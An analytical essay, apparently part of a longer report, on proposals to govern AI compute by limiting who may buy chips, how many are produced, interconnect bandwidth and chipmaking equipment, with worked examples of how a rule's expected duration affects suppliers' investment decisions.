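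A limit on how many chips each approved customer may buy could go further. Suppose suppliers can make a million accelerators a year, but only ten companies have licences and each may buy 50,000. Half the output would then have no legal buyer, and suppliers would have to cut production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes buyer quotas in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop large training runs.

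They also propose chips that stop or slow down after a set number of operations unless a regulator renews their licence. They think companies could add a simple version to existing chips within a year through a software update, although a determined owner might be able to bypass it. If a regulator used these licences only to stop large training runs, they would affect chip production much as a training cap would. But customers might order fewer chips if they feared that a regulator could switch the chips off.

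Both the Pause Button plan and the MIRI draft would allow direct limits on interconnect bandwidth. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips so that a cluster could serve existing models but not train large new ones. Such a rule would immediately reduce demand for fast scale-out networks. It would have to exempt links inside a rack, because inference also needs them.

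Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that bandwidth limits will work for long. They cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models of similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. If this method works for frontier models, a bandwidth limit would do less to prevent large training runs. Suppliers could still lose sales of fast networks, either because of the rule or because developers no longer needed them.

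### Production quotas

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) suggested a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar suggestion in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100, and would pause work on the parts of the supply chain most useful for making more of it.

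Neither of them expected governments to adopt this soon. Karnofsky was more worried about a temporary ban on large training runs that didn't restrict hardware production or work on algorithms. He thought "extraordinarily fast progress" might follow when such a ban ended. Even so, he would probably have supported an American law that stopped larger training runs without limiting hardware, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger.

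Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how a production limit might work. Governments would define which AI chips it covered, agree on a total, and divide it among their manufacturers. A company would need a licence to make chips above a set amount. If it exceeded its quota, it could lose the licence or its access to lithography machines and design software. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no figure for the total.

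The proposal for a quota on AI chip production is based partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for controlled drugs, which are set according to expected legitimate use. Legitimate demand for AI chips would be harder to estimate because it changes much faster than demand for most medicines. The proposal also cites a 1933 American law that used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less. A government could similarly pay TSMC to leave packaging lines idle, which would make the company less likely to resist a quota.

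The MIRI draft would let factories continue making AI chips if inspectors could follow each chip from production to an approved data centre. Otherwise, production would stop until they could. Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring within 120 days. The United States and China could also agree to limit the world's annual output. The draft doesn't specify a number, only that the limit should allow owners to replace old chips and expand modestly.

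Limiting chip production to replacements alone would be strict. Suppose the world has 100 units of installed compute, suppliers sold 60 of them in the past year, and every chip lasts exactly five years. Replacing all 100 units as they wear out over the next five years would take an average of 20 units a year, a third of the past year's sales.

If the quota followed actual retirements, it would allow only about 16 units in the first three years, because most of the chips would still be new, and then 60 in the fifth year. Suppliers would have to leave lines nearly idle for several years while keeping enough staff and machines to restart them. A regulator could avoid this by allowing the same amount each year. Either way, suppliers would need no new factories for AI chips unless the limit also allowed for growth.

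A production quota should count computing power rather than chips. Nvidia has recently increased 16-bit arithmetic per GPU by about 42 per cent a year, so a fixed number of chips would provide almost three times as much new computing power by the third year. The MIRI draft would prevent this by restricting research on better AI chips and on ways to make them. That restriction could slow growth a lot even without a production limit. For example, if installed compute started at 100 units, suppliers had sold 60 units in the past year, and spending stayed flat, installed compute would reach 280 units in three years if chips stopped improving. It would reach 520 if each dollar kept buying about 49 per cent more computing power every year, as it has recently.

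### Limits on chipmaking machines

Under the MIRI draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale or transfer of equipment for making them. Scher and colleagues favor the stricter rule for equipment because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. They worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

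This clause could slow production more than the draft's production quota. Washington and Beijing would have to agree to set a quota, but either could block a new lithography machine for TSMC by withholding approval. If they agreed on nothing, existing factories would keep running but capacity would stop growing.

If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep expanding for roughly another year by installing the ones it had already received. After that, it could make more AI processors only by making fewer phone and PC chips or by increasing the output of its existing machines.

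How far TSMC could increase AI chip production by switching existing lines to it would depend on the year. AI chips took only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers in 2025, so TSMC could in principle have made eight times as many without adding machines. By 2027, AI chips are likely to take 86 per cent of its 3-nanometre output, and using all of those lines for AI would let TSMC make only 16 per cent more AI chips on them.

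A limit on machines for packaging and HBM would slow AI chip production sooner, because AI chips already use nearly all of that capacity. It would also do less harm to phone and PC makers, which mostly don't need either. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking these machines alongside lithography systems. A government that wanted to limit only AI chips could start with the packaging and HBM machines.

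### The case for and against acting on production

Governments would have few companies to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants can run the 5-nanometre process that TSMC has used for most AI chips. Just as few companies make lithography machines and HBM. To replace these suppliers in secret, a country would need years and a lot of equipment that other governments could notice.

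Long lead times also make production limits slower to undo. Developers can switch a cluster from inference to training within hours if a training cap fails, but if a production limit fails after several years, they have to wait for new chips and perhaps new factories. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to develop superhuman AI.

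They nevertheless decided against a ban on making AI chips, because they think inspectors could track new chips and they want people to keep benefiting from existing models. A production limit would make access to those models scarcer and more expensive, especially if demand kept growing. Phone and PC makers might benefit from the spare wafers if the limit applied only to AI chips, but a limit on lithography machines would hurt them too.

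Safety researchers would have to compete with paying customers for fewer chips. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations that exceed its training limits but doesn't reserve chips for them, though a government could. Researchers could also do useful work on the chips already installed. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that they could learn "a huge amount" about AI alignment from existing models.

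One commenter on Karnofsky's post predicted that a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC. The commenter added that the public would probably oppose the pause because of large job losses and a fall in the stock market. Another replied that the damage would depend on the details, because if governments also required chips that regulators could monitor, today's leading companies might keep their position by developing them.

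Production outside the agreement is a bigger problem for some plans than for others. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as places that could divide up a quota. They account for nearly all leading production, but the list leaves out China. Huawei's planned output for 2026 was small by comparison, but its share would grow if the others could not increase production. The resulting shortage would also let producers outside the agreement charge more. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making China one of its two leading members, which is politically much harder.

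Taiwan might be unable to sign a treaty because most countries don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but still accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would make factories log every batch of wafers, so that inspectors could compare the records with shipments. Inspectors would also need to know which chips to count. Today's leading AI chips are easy to recognise by their HBM and their circuits for matrix multiplication, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A quota limited to chips with HBM, for example, would leave out powerful graphics cards that use other memory. Designers would also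 have a reason to build products just outside the definition, as Nvidia did with the H20.

### How long a supplier must expect a rule to last

A short pause can stop a lot of training without changing any factory plans, while a gradual limit might stop little training but change those plans. Suppose a broad restriction slows the growth of installed compute that customers want from 2.5-fold a year to 2.3-fold. In the earlier example, they would buy 130 units in the first year instead of 150, and a backlog of orders for 20 units would make up the difference. In the third year they would buy 688 units instead of 938, so suppliers would need 27 per cent less capacity.

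Christiano's suggested limit on the growth of frontier training compute could slow chip production, but only if it also lowered expected demand for inference and experiments. Final training runs use too few chips to have this effect alone. For a regulator, the advantage over a total ban is that suppliers could calculate future demand from a published schedule instead of guessing when the ban might end.

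For a rule without a schedule, a supplier has to estimate how likely it is to remain in force:

expected loss of orders = chance that the rule is in force × share of the factory's orders that it removes

Suppose a factory takes three years to build and earns back its cost only if it sells at least 80 per cent of its capacity over its first five years. The supplier should cancel the factory if it expects to lose orders for more than 20 per cent of that capacity. The table shows how large the loss of orders would have to be while the restriction was in force to justify cancelling.

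| Chance that the rule ends in any year | Chance that it is in force when the factory opens | Average chance over the factory's first five years | Loss of orders that would justify cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5% | No loss is large enough |
| 20% | 51% | 34% | 58% |
| 10% | 73% | 60% | 33% |
| 5% | 86% | 78% | 26% |

A new factory loses a larger share of its orders than the industry as a whole, because suppliers fill their existing lines first. For a supplier that had planned to double its capacity, as in the earlier example, the share is twice as large. A halt to capability research, which removes about 33 per cent of AI chip use, would therefore remove about 66 per cent of the work for its new lines. The supplier should cancel the new lines if it expects the halt to last five years on average (a 20 per cent chance of ending each year), but keep building if it expects an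 average of two years.

A cap on final training runs would remove only 6 to 14 per cent of the new lines' work. That isn't enough to justify cancelling them, even if the supplier expects the cap to last 20 years. Cancelling would make sense only if the supplier also expected the cap to reduce other demand for AI chips, so that total orders fell by about 13 per cent or more.

These thresholds assume that the supplier can't sell the capacity to anyone else. If phone makers would take half of the lost work, a halt would remove only 33 per cent, and the supplier would have to expect the halt to last about ten years. The supplier might also keep investing, as Samsung did in the memory downturn, to be ready when the halt ended. A chipmaker that cancels a factory has to consider whether a rival will build one and take its customers when demand returns. A production quota removes this worry, because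 the rival can't expand either.

The form of a rule affects how long suppliers expect it to last. Karnofsky thought it would be bad to pause training through executive orders that the next government would probably overturn. A chipmaker would have little reason to plan around such an order, whereas a law with broad support might lead it to delay a factory. New York's one-year halt will end before a factory begun in 2026 can open. The Texas order had no end date, and National Law Review advised lenders to allow for open-ended delays, but chipmakers could reasonably expect Texas to resume connections once regulators finished their audit.
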